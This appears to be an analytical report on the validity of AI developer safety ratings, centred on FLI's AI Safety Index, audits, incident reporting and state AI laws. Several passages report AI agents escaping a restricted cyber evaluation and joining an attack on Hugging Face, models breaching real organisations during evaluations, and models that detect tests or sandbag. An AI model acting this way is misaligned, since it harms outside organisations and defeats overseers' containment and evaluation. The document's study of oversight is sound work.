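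The Information Sharing grade also depends on a company's political positions. Under FLI's grading scale, an A requires a company to advocate stronger safety standards in public and to lawmakers, while a D covers messages that play down the risks. Mistral's chief executive has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". This may suggest that Mistral doesn't take those risks seriously enough, but he stated his opinion openly.

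### Two indicators about FLI

One of the ten Information Sharing indicators records whether a company answered FLI's own survey. Another records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

FLI defines the second indicator as support for an open letter from a broad coalition, without mentioning any role of its own. But in the same grading sheet's entry on Z.ai, FLI calls the letter "the FLI's superintelligence statement". FLI therefore gives companies credit for supporting its own campaign. Axios notes that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns.

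FLI's justification is that endorsing the statement publicly commits a company to restraint. That is reasonable if the company's leaders sign and then act accordingly. But a developer could test its models carefully and still not sign because it thinks a ban is unworkable. A developer could also sign and test very little. Z.ai's chief executive was the only one of the nine companies' leaders to sign, yet Z.ai got an F for both Risk Assessment and Existential Safety. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI also signed, but their signatures are weak evidence of how those companies will behave.

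The two indicators can't explain the order of the top three companies, because all three answered the survey and all their leaders declined to endorse the statement. They could explain why Z.ai came fifth and Alibaba Cloud sixth. Z.ai met both indicators, Alibaba Cloud met neither, and their overall scores differ by 0.01. If the two indicators raised Z.ai's Information Sharing average by more than about 0.06 of a grade point, they determined the order of these two companies.

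### xAI and the missing survey

xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey. In December 2025, FLI's chair Max Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that four of the five American companies now responded, with Meta the only holdout. By Summer 2026, Meta had answered and xAI had not, so the total was still four of five.

The companies' scores changed roughly as one would expect if answering the survey helped:

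| Answered the survey | Companies | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Both editions | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Z.ai | −0.01, −0.03, −0.07, −0.24 |
| Summer 2026 only | Meta | +0.22 |
| Winter 2025 only | xAI | −0.52 |
| Neither edition | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | −0.11, −0.55 |

One indicator gives companies credit for answering the survey, but their answers could affect their scores much more than that indicator does. Sixteen of the 35 questions are about whistleblowing, which three of the four Governance indicators also cover. A company that doesn't publish its whistleblowing policy can still get credit by describing it in the survey.

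A comparison with the grades in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition gives this explanation only weak support. xAI's letter grades fell by a total of 2.6 points across the six domains, and 2.0 of those points came from Governance and Information Sharing, the domains that the survey affects most directly. But DeepSeek also lost 2.0 points in those domains, although it answered neither survey, and Z.ai answered both and still fell from a D to an F in Governance.

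Something other than the survey must therefore have lowered some of these grades. Two of the eight reviewers had left the panel and one had joined. Reviewers also criticised xAI for reasons unrelated to the survey, including "gaping holes" in its tests of dangerous capabilities.

Even if the missing survey explained the entire 0.52 fall in xAI's score, it could not explain all three places xAI dropped. Adding the 0.52 back would raise xAI only to fifth place, with 1.17, because Meta had risen to 1.32. To overtake Z.ai for fifth place, xAI would need to recover a little over 0.23, or about 44% of what it lost. Meta's rise may also be partly due to the survey, but nobody can work out how much without the reviewers' individual grades.

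Answering a survey question can also hurt a company. OpenAI told FLI that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority when a model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. FLI then recommended that OpenAI commit to doing so. A company that also lacked such a policy could have withheld that evidence from FLI by leaving the question blank.

Mishandled answers could also distort the scores. FLI's appendix appears to print Google DeepMind's explanation of late changes to its Gemini 3.1 Pro model under OpenAI's name as well as its own. Reviewers who relied on that entry would have judged OpenAI on another company's answer.

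### Disclosure as a safety practice

Disclosure can make AI safer by giving outsiders something to check. FLI gives this reason for scoring companies on whether they publish their *system prompts*, the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves. In 2025, unauthorised changes to the prompt of xAI's Grok model led it first to censor political content and later to make racially charged statements. xAI responded by publishing its prompts, so outsiders could look for similar changes.

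That only works if the published prompts are complete and up to date. FLI recorded the last update to xAI's prompts as December 2025. Anthropic also publishes its prompts but leaves out the descriptions of the tools its model can use.

Publishing a promise also makes it easier to notice when a company abandons it. Reviewers could criticise Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their commitments to pause development because earlier versions were public. They could not make the same criticism of DeepSeek, which has no published framework. If companies lost points for broken promises but not for missing ones, they would have a reason not to make any.

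A developer deserves some credit for disclosing a bad practice, but the practice is still bad. When OpenAI told FLI that outside testing had finished only after broad use inside the company, it gave the public useful information about a possible danger. That answer should raise a transparency score and lower a safety score, a difference that averaging the two would hide.

Indices also differ in what they count as disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave xAI 14 points out of 100, below Alibaba's 26 and DeepSeek's 32. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a C for Information Sharing, above DeepSeek's C- and Alibaba Cloud's D+.

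Part of the reason is that the two indices cover different things. The Stanford index covers subjects such as training data and computing power, while FLI gives credit for system prompts and survey answers. Stanford (2025) reported that ten of the companies it scored disclosed no key information about their environmental impact. A company's water use is not evidence of whether its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, though it may well matter to the public.

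### Different laws

FLI summarises Chinese rules to make its comparison fairer, but the summaries often can't show what a company has done. The sheet's text on incident reporting is the same for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It describes the legal duty to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities, but not whether any of the three has complied.

The summary contains almost nothing that reviewers could credit under Risk Assessment. FLI found no binding Chinese rules or national standards that explicitly covered extreme risks from the most advanced models, and all three Chinese companies got an F. For a voluntary reporting scheme set up by the G7 countries, FLI's sheet notes that the three companies submitted nothing and are not based in a G7 country. A reviewer could mark them down for not submitting or disregard it.

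Legal duties may deserve more credit than voluntary promises, because a company can't relax a law when its competitors become less careful. Under the Chinese rules that FLI summarises, fines can also reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. But those rules mostly cover things like unlawful content and labelling, so they are a poor substitute for a promise to test whether a model can help design a virus.

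Comparing companies under the same laws avoids much of this problem. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.40 higher than DeepSeek. Both operate under Chinese rules, and neither answered the survey or had published a safety framework. Meta scored 0.45 higher than Alibaba Cloud, but it faces different laws, answered the survey and had published a framework. The gap between the two Chinese companies is therefore better evidence of a difference in safety, even though it is slightly smaller.

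### Open models and unequal abilities

Mistral objected to being ranked last, telling Axios that FLI's approach penalises open models. It releases its models' weights, so customers can run the models themselves and add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that outsiders can scrutinise open models, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is a risk too.

The objection is strongest for indicators that assume the developer stays in control of the model. One indicator covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, but this is very hard to prevent once customers have the weights. FLI also has no indicator that gives companies credit for letting researchers examine the weights, although researchers can then run tests that they can't run on a closed model.

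Mistral can still test for dangerous capabilities before releasing open weights, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers, but it got an F in all three of those domains. Stanford distinguishes an open model, whose weights are available, from a transparent company, which explains what it does.

Releasing weights can also make a model more dangerous, because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. iAfrica reports that open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones in Gray Swan's tests. A lower safety score for an open model may therefore be fair.

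The companies' models also differ in how much damage they could do. Suppose that without safeguards, one developer's model would enable 100 serious attacks a year and a rival's weaker model would enable five. If the first developer's safeguards stop 90% of the attacks and the rival's stop 20%, the first model still leads to ten attacks and the second to four, so the first developer causes more harm despite its much better safeguards.

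FLI doesn't adjust its scores for this difference. Mistral and DeepSeek may have less to test for than Anthropic, whose Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The grades might still fairly measure how responsibly each company behaves, but they are not estimates of how much danger each one creates.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

A good benchmark result is only limited evidence of safety. FLI's reviewers described passing the benchmarks as clearing "basic functionality". OpenAI had some of the strongest benchmark results in the index while facing a lawsuit over a user's suicide.

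Benchmarks can also understate what a persistent attacker could do. iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests. If a model blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Some models may detect that they are being tested. Meta told FLI that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had checked its model for awareness of evaluations. OpenAI told FLI that Apollo had checked its model for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. If a model behaves more safely when it detects a benchmark, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use.

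The parts of safety can also conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes recent research in which improving safety reduced accuracy and improving privacy reduced fairness. A medical chatbot that refused every question about drugs would never give a dangerous dose, but it also couldn't help a patient who needed to know how much was safe to take. The report adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely publish results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that there is no standardised data for tracking fairness and privacy over time.

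eWeek cautions that a company's strong score for disclosure or governance doesn't show how its model will behave in a specific deployment. One of FLI's reviewers worried that companies could promote their products as safer than rivals' when the differences were marginal for the largest risks. A ranking could make this easier, because even a marginal difference puts one company first.

### The 2026 incidents as a test

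Incidents that became public after FLI's evidence deadline of 3 June 2026 are a rough test of its ranking. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were probably responsible. By August, eWeek was citing the escape of OpenAI models from a restricted cyber evaluation as a warning about containment.

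On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in FLI's index. Ranking developers by the break-ins they had disclosed would put both near the bottom. The incidents neither support FLI's order nor show that it is backwards.

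There are too few incidents to establish a pattern, and they are hard to count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. That could count as one containment failure or as 700 cases of agents behaving badly. The choice would greatly change a ranking based on incident counts, though it would hardly matter for judging OpenAI's safeguards.

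The timing also makes the breaches an imperfect test of prediction. Anthropic's evaluations went back to April, so some of the breaches may have happened before FLI's deadline. If so, the reviewers missed an existing problem rather than failing to forecast a new one, and they could hardly have detected it because Anthropic had not yet disclosed it.

Developers with the most capable agents are also more exposed to this kind of accident. An agent has to be good at hacking to break into a company, so a weaker agent with the same freedom might have done no harm. Developers that run more cyber evaluations also give their agents more chances to escape from one. FLI rewards this testing under Risk Assessment, so more testing can raise both a company's score and its number of incidents. Raw incident counts are therefore a poor way to compare developers, though this doesn't excuse a test that reaches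 a real organisation.

Incidents at different developers may not be independent. In FLI's survey, OpenAI and Meta both named the company Irregular as an outside tester of their models' cyber capabilities. If two developers had incidents because a shared contractor had set up a test badly, the incidents would be evidence of a single mistake.

Developers also differ in how likely they are to notice an incident and disclose it. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, the public might never have found out.

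Suppose one developer's agents run for 10 million hours and break into an outside system once every million hours. The developer notices 90% of the ten break-ins and discloses all of those, so the public hears of nine. A second developer's agents run for 500,000 hours but break in at ten times the rate, causing five break-ins. It notices 20% of them and discloses half of those, so the public hears of 0.5 on average. The second developer has ten times the break-in rate but one-eighteenth as many disclosed incidents.

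The incidents fit FLI's absolute grades better than its ranking. Both companies got a D+ for Existential Safety, which includes how well they monitor and control models used internally. In the survey, OpenAI described a system that monitored its standard internal coding agents. Reviewers could credit this description, but they had no way to find out whether OpenAI could contain its agents during a cyber evaluation.

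A fair test would need each developer's exposure, such as how many hours its agents had run with network access and how many of those hours were in cyber evaluations. Researchers would also need to know how capable the agents were, which contractor ran each test, and what share of the activity logs the developer had searched for break-ins. Every developer would have to use the same definition of an incident, include incidents that did no damage, and give the dates when each one happened and was disclosed. Mandatory incident reports could supply some of this information.

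Even then, the test would need far more incidents than the public knows about. If two developers had equal exposure and one was twice as likely to have a break-in, researchers would need about 70 break-ins across the two for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

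## What would make published scores for AI developers more valid

Raters could correct some faults in AI safety scores in their next edition by changing how they turn evidence into grades. Other faults arise because developers decide what evidence outsiders see, and correcting those requires access that developers grant voluntarily or are required by law to give.

### Criteria and raters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives its reviewers a grading scale for each domain of the AI Safety Index and lets them decide how much each indicator counts. If it wrote a scale for every indicator instead, readers could see which practices earned a company its grade. FLI could also grade separately how well a company looks for danger and how well it prevents harm, which its Risk Assessment scale now combines.

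Written criteria help only if they are precise. NRC inspectors had written questions for deciding whether a problem was worth recording, but they could still argue that almost any shortcoming qualified. Precise criteria take longer to write and can miss unforeseen good practices. A rater that updates its criteria also has to rescore the previous edition, or readers can't tell whether a score changed because of the company or the new criteria.

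At least two people should then score each company on each indicator without seeing each other's scores. FLI's 37 indicators and nine companies make 333 combinations. If each score took 15 minutes, two raters per combination would need about 167 hours in total, or about 24 hours for each of seven reviewers. That is a lot to ask of senior academics, but FLI could pay trained raters to do it and keep the panel for disputed cases.

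Staff could also replace the names of companies and models with letters, so that a rater's general opinion of Anthropic or xAI affects individual marks less. This would work only partly, because an expert would recognise Anthropic's framework or the scandal over Grok's images.

A rater should also publish how often its scorers agreed, corrected for chance agreement. A common measure is *Cohen's kappa*, (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of items on which two scorers agree and c is the share expected by chance. Suppose two scorers each mark a practice as absent in 80% of cases and present in 20%, and they agree on 80% of cases. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which means the scorers are only 38% of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

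FLI could publish this figure without revealing any reviewer's grades. The main drawback may be that a low figure would embarrass it. Even if the figure were high, the evidence given to all the reviewers could contain mistakes, such as the Google DeepMind answer that FLI's appendix appears to print under OpenAI's name. FLI could catch many of these by letting each company check the evidence about it before grading, much as the NRC's commissioners let plant owners comment in 1981. A company has little reason to correct errors in its favour, so someone else would have to look for those.

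### Bands, profiles and missing evidence

A rater that knows how much its reviewers disagree can work out which companies it can tell apart. With five independent reviewers whose grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, as in the earlier example, two overall scores must differ by about 0.35 to be significantly different at the usual 5% level. In FLI's Summer 2026 scores, 29 of the 36 pairs of companies differ by that much. If each reviewer favours the same companies in every domain, the required difference rises to about 0.87, and only 18 pairs meet it.

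Bands are easier to read than a list of pairs. FLI could put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in one band, Meta in the next and the other five in a third. Reporters could then no longer write that Z.ai had beaten Alibaba Cloud. But on the stricter test, Meta's score differs significantly from OpenAI's but not from Google DeepMind's, so any boundary between bands will separate some companies that may be equally good. Bands also give a company less reason to make small improvements, and wide bands can stop distinguishing between organisations, as the NRC's columns nearly have.

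FLI could also drop the overall score and publish only the six domain grades. Someone who cares most about extreme risks could then look at the Existential Safety grade, and nobody would have to accept FLI's equal weights. Outsiders might still average the grades themselves, as they could with the NRC's old SALP scores, but FLI would no longer endorse the result.

Published scores would be more valid if they marked missing evidence separately from poor practice. Suppose a rater scores ten practices from 0 to 3. One developer discloses all ten and gets 15 points out of 30. Another discloses six and gets 12 out of 18. If the rater averages only the disclosed practices, the second developer ranks higher, with 2.0 against 1.5, and has a reason to hide its weak spots. If the rater scores undisclosed practices as zero, the second developer ranks lower, with 12 points against 15, although its true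 total could be anything from 12 to 24. Publishing that range would show that the evidence doesn't establish which developer should rank higher. The drawback is that a very secretive company gets a range too wide to be useful, and can claim to belong at the top of it.

### One indicator under these rules

An indicator for the timing of outside safety tests might use these marks:

| Mark | What the evidence has to show |
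|---|---|
| 3 | Outsiders finished testing before broad use inside the company, and could publish their results without its approval |
| 2 | Outsiders finished before broad internal use, but the company controlled publication |
| 1 | Outsiders finished before public release, but after broad internal use had begun |
| 0 | No outsider finished testing before public release |
| ND | The company has not disclosed enough to choose a mark |

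Two raters would separately read the company's system card and survey answers, choose a mark and quote the passage that justified it. If they disagreed, a third would decide, but the original marks would be kept for the agreement statistics. The raters would also note whether the tester had confirmed the company's account.

Based on their answers to FLI's survey, OpenAI would get a 1, provided its testers finished before public release, and Z.ai would get a 0. A company that had said nothing would get ND. The marks don't reflect how demanding the tests were. A quick and easy test in the first week would score higher than a thorough one in the sixth, so the quality of the tests needs a separate indicator.

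### Auditors and resident evaluators

An auditor who can read the test records and interview the people who ran the tests has a much better chance of finding out whether OpenAI's answer is accurate, which better scoring can't establish. Auditors could also examine practices that FLI leaves out, such as how well a company protects its model weights.

Developers including OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, which FLI thinks limits the testers' independence. FLI now asks in its survey about each evaluator's financial and governance ties to the company. Even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may hope for next year's contract. A regulator could address this by choosing the auditor and collecting the fee from the developer.

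To compare developers, auditors also have to ask all of them the same questions about what they did. An audit of whether developers kept their promises would fault one that promised monthly outside tests and carried out 11 in a year, but pass one that promised only to consider outside testing and then considered it.

Evaluators who work inside a company all year, like the NRC's resident inspectors, would see more than an annual auditor. They could watch how staff use a new model before its release, a period that FLI considers largely unassessed. Placing two evaluators at each of nine companies would take only 18 people, whereas INPO had about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

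The larger drawback for developers would be letting outsiders see unreleased models and trade secrets. Resident evaluators can also grow too close to the people they work beside, and evaluators at different companies may apply different standards, as the NRC's regions did. Rotating the evaluators and having them all judge the same test cases would reduce both problems. They would also need the right to report what they find to someone outside the company.

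### What current rules require

None of the main rules for AI developers requires resident evaluators, and only Illinois will make developers publish what an outside auditor found.

| Rule | Outside audit or evaluation | Incident reports | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | No duty | Within 15 days | Developers' frameworks and model reports, and anonymised incident information each year from 2027 |
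| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No duty | Within 72 hours | Developers' own disclosures |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 | Within 72 hours | Redacted audit reports and developers' own disclosures |
| California SB 813, criteria due by January 2028 | Voluntary | No duty | Designation criteria |
| California AB 1405, registry due by January 2029 | Auditors must register | No duty | A register of auditors |
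| EU code of practice, since August 2025 | Expected, with exceptions | To the EU's AI Office | Summaries where needed |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Promised, with no common method | No promise | No promise to publish |

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and describe any deviation. Outsiders will be able to use these reports to compare named developers, but the law requires each developer to comply with a safety framework it writes itself, so a developer that promises little will find it easier to pass. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer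 large enough to need an audit.

According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the other states and the EU rely more on what developers report about themselves. Self-reports can still become more reliable. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives FLI more reason to believe what large developers publish. But the law also lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, which gives these developers another reason to promise less.

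In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about the auditors. Under one of them, SB 813, the state will designate organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The organisations may charge market rates, but can't make the fee depend on the result. Their yearly reports to the state will cover their methods, funding and governance, but need not include what they found at any company.

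AB 1405 will stop unregistered auditors from carrying out audits that companies need in order to comply with state law. The auditor gives its report to the company, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An early draft barred auditors from taking a job at a company within 12 months of auditing it. The official summary of the final version includes only a ban on seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

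These laws could still make later audits more comparable. SB 813 directs the state to align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable, partly for comparability. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements. If auditors in Illinois adopted California's criteria, their reports would be easier to compare.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding law. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office, so much of the most useful evidence will stay with officials. New York's RAISE Act has no audit requirement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

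In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who will report to a committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies agreed to meet and develop shared standards. Even if they do, the accord covers only five of the nine companies in FLI's index, which does not include Nvidia.

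### Incident reports that would allow comparison

California's incident reports will be nearly useless for comparing developers because the state legislature defines a *critical safety incident* narrowly. The term covers deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

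A developer could argue that this definition leaves out most break-ins like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, since nobody is known to have been hurt. Those break-ins are the precursors that might be common enough to count. The report also doesn't have to include any measure of exposure, such as how many hours the developer's agents ran. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state will produce only anonymised, aggregated information, so a total of 12 incidents in a year wouldn't show how many each developer had.

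Different state definitions could make the counts harder to combine. Levi and colleagues say New York's threshold for catastrophic risk is 100 people. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in both California's law and New York's amended law, so the difference may have disappeared.

A better reporting system would name the developer, include break-ins that did no damage and use a common unit, such as incidents per million hours that agents ran with network access. The NRC already counts reactors' unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. California's legislators kept the reports secret because details could threaten public safety, but a state could publish the counts and hours alone.

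Naming developers would also give them a reason to look less carefully for incidents. A regulator could copy the NRC and waive fines for minor problems that a company finds and fixes itself. The regulator would still need auditors to search a sample of each developer's activity logs.

### Private and public ratings

Companies may be more candid with a rater who keeps the results private, as INPO does. INPO also says that its members try to keep its documents out of lawsuits. Under those terms, an AI developer might show an evaluator its internal report on a near miss, but refuse if the report could later appear in a wrongful-death case.

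INPO argues that plants have become much better because the industry pursued excellence with INPO's support. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. The NRC regulated the same plants throughout, so the decline doesn't show how much INPO's private ratings contributed. The ratings don't show the improvement either, because INPO raised its standards over the years and the number of plants rated 1 or 2 stayed about the same.

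A rater that keeps its scores confidential has little influence over a company that refuses to take part. Four of the nine companies didn't answer FLI's latest survey, but FLI could still publish grades for them. Employees, customers and lawmakers can use published grades to put pressure on a company whose managers don't care what other developers think. Outsiders can also check a public rater's work, which they can't do with INPO's unpublished numbers.

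INPO benefited from conditions that AI developers mostly don't share. The utilities that set it up recognised that what any one of them did would affect them all. The Price-Anderson Act gives them a direct financial stake in each other's safety, because if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of other reactors have to contribute. AI developers would also suffer if a rival's disaster led to harsh new laws, but they have no comparable shared fund. A smaller failure at one developer might send its customers to another.

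Nuclear plants also have a strong regulator. An owner that INPO suspended would find it harder to get insurance, and the NRC could shut down its plant. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend an owner. AI developers have no equivalent licensing agency, though governments can still intervene. FLI reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. An occasional order like this is a weak substitute for a regulator that monitors every company and can follow up a peer reviewer's warnings.

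Peer review is also easier among nuclear plants because they are similar enough that an operator from one can often judge the work at another, which lets INPO borrow reviewers from other plants. AI models, by contrast, can change a great deal within months, and many of the people who understand the most advanced ones work for direct competitors. An OpenAI engineer who reviewed Anthropic's unreleased model would learn things that OpenAI could use.

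These differences make a wholly private scheme a poor fit for AI developers. Independent evaluators could instead review confidential evidence and publish scores on a common set of indicators, leaving out details that would help attackers or competitors. Developers would probably be less candid than under a private scheme, but the public would at least learn which companies had refused access.

### When companies aim for the score

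Companies have a reason to raise any published score in the easiest way they can. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines this problem in England's health service, where officials published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services. Ambulance crews had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Reported performance improved sharply, but about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. Services also differed widely in which calls they classed as life-threatening.

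An AI developer could similarly define incidents narrowly, or test for a dangerous capability in a way that makes its model unlikely to cross the developer's own threshold. It could also raise its score by signing a pledge. FLI reports that companies without a safety framework still got some credit in that domain for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

Auditors can make scores harder to inflate by checking a random sample of reported results against the original records. Raters can help by adding a few indicators that they don't announce in advance. FLI keeps most of its indicators stable so that readers can follow changes over time, but this means companies also know what to prepare for. Unannounced indicators should cover things that any careful developer would do anyway, because covering unusual practices would seem unfair.

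The index may have changed what companies do as well as what they publish. For example, FLI credits Meta with more internal and external testing. But there is no evidence that the index caused this, and much of the evidence for the extra testing comes from Meta. What companies do can also differ from their written policies. Reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud were inconsistent with their policies.

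Records of OpenAI's outside tests could provide better evidence of whether FLI's index changes the company's conduct. FLI has recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff start using a model widely. Later test records could show whether OpenAI has begun to do this or has only changed its paperwork. To judge whether the index caused the change, researchers could check whether OpenAI had made similar improvements in practices that FLI doesn't score.

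### Which faults would remain

The faults in current scores fall into three groups, depending on what it would take to remove them.

| What it would take | Faults |
|---|---|
| Better scoring | Hidden disagreement between reviewers, ranks based on tiny gaps, totals that depend on disputed weights, no distinction between silence and bad practice, and credit for supporting the rater's own campaign |
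| Compulsory access | Claims that nobody can verify, secret tests and incidents, unknown exposure, and practices that companies don't disclose |
| No available remedy | Too few disasters to test forecasts of disaster, and too few companies to test an order |

FLI could correct most of the first group within one edition. The second group will shrink unevenly, because the main duties in the California and Illinois laws apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, and a state may struggle to enforce an audit requirement on a company abroad. A ranking of all nine companies could therefore compare audited developers with unaudited ones.

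The third group would remain even if raters had perfect access. To test FLI's order, researchers could compare it with a later ranking of the same companies by their incident rates. With nine companies, the two orders would need a correlation of about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level, and with five they would have to match perfectly. More editions of the index would add little, because they would mostly score the same companies again. Counting near misses could provide more events, but researchers would still need a risk model to link them to catastrophes.
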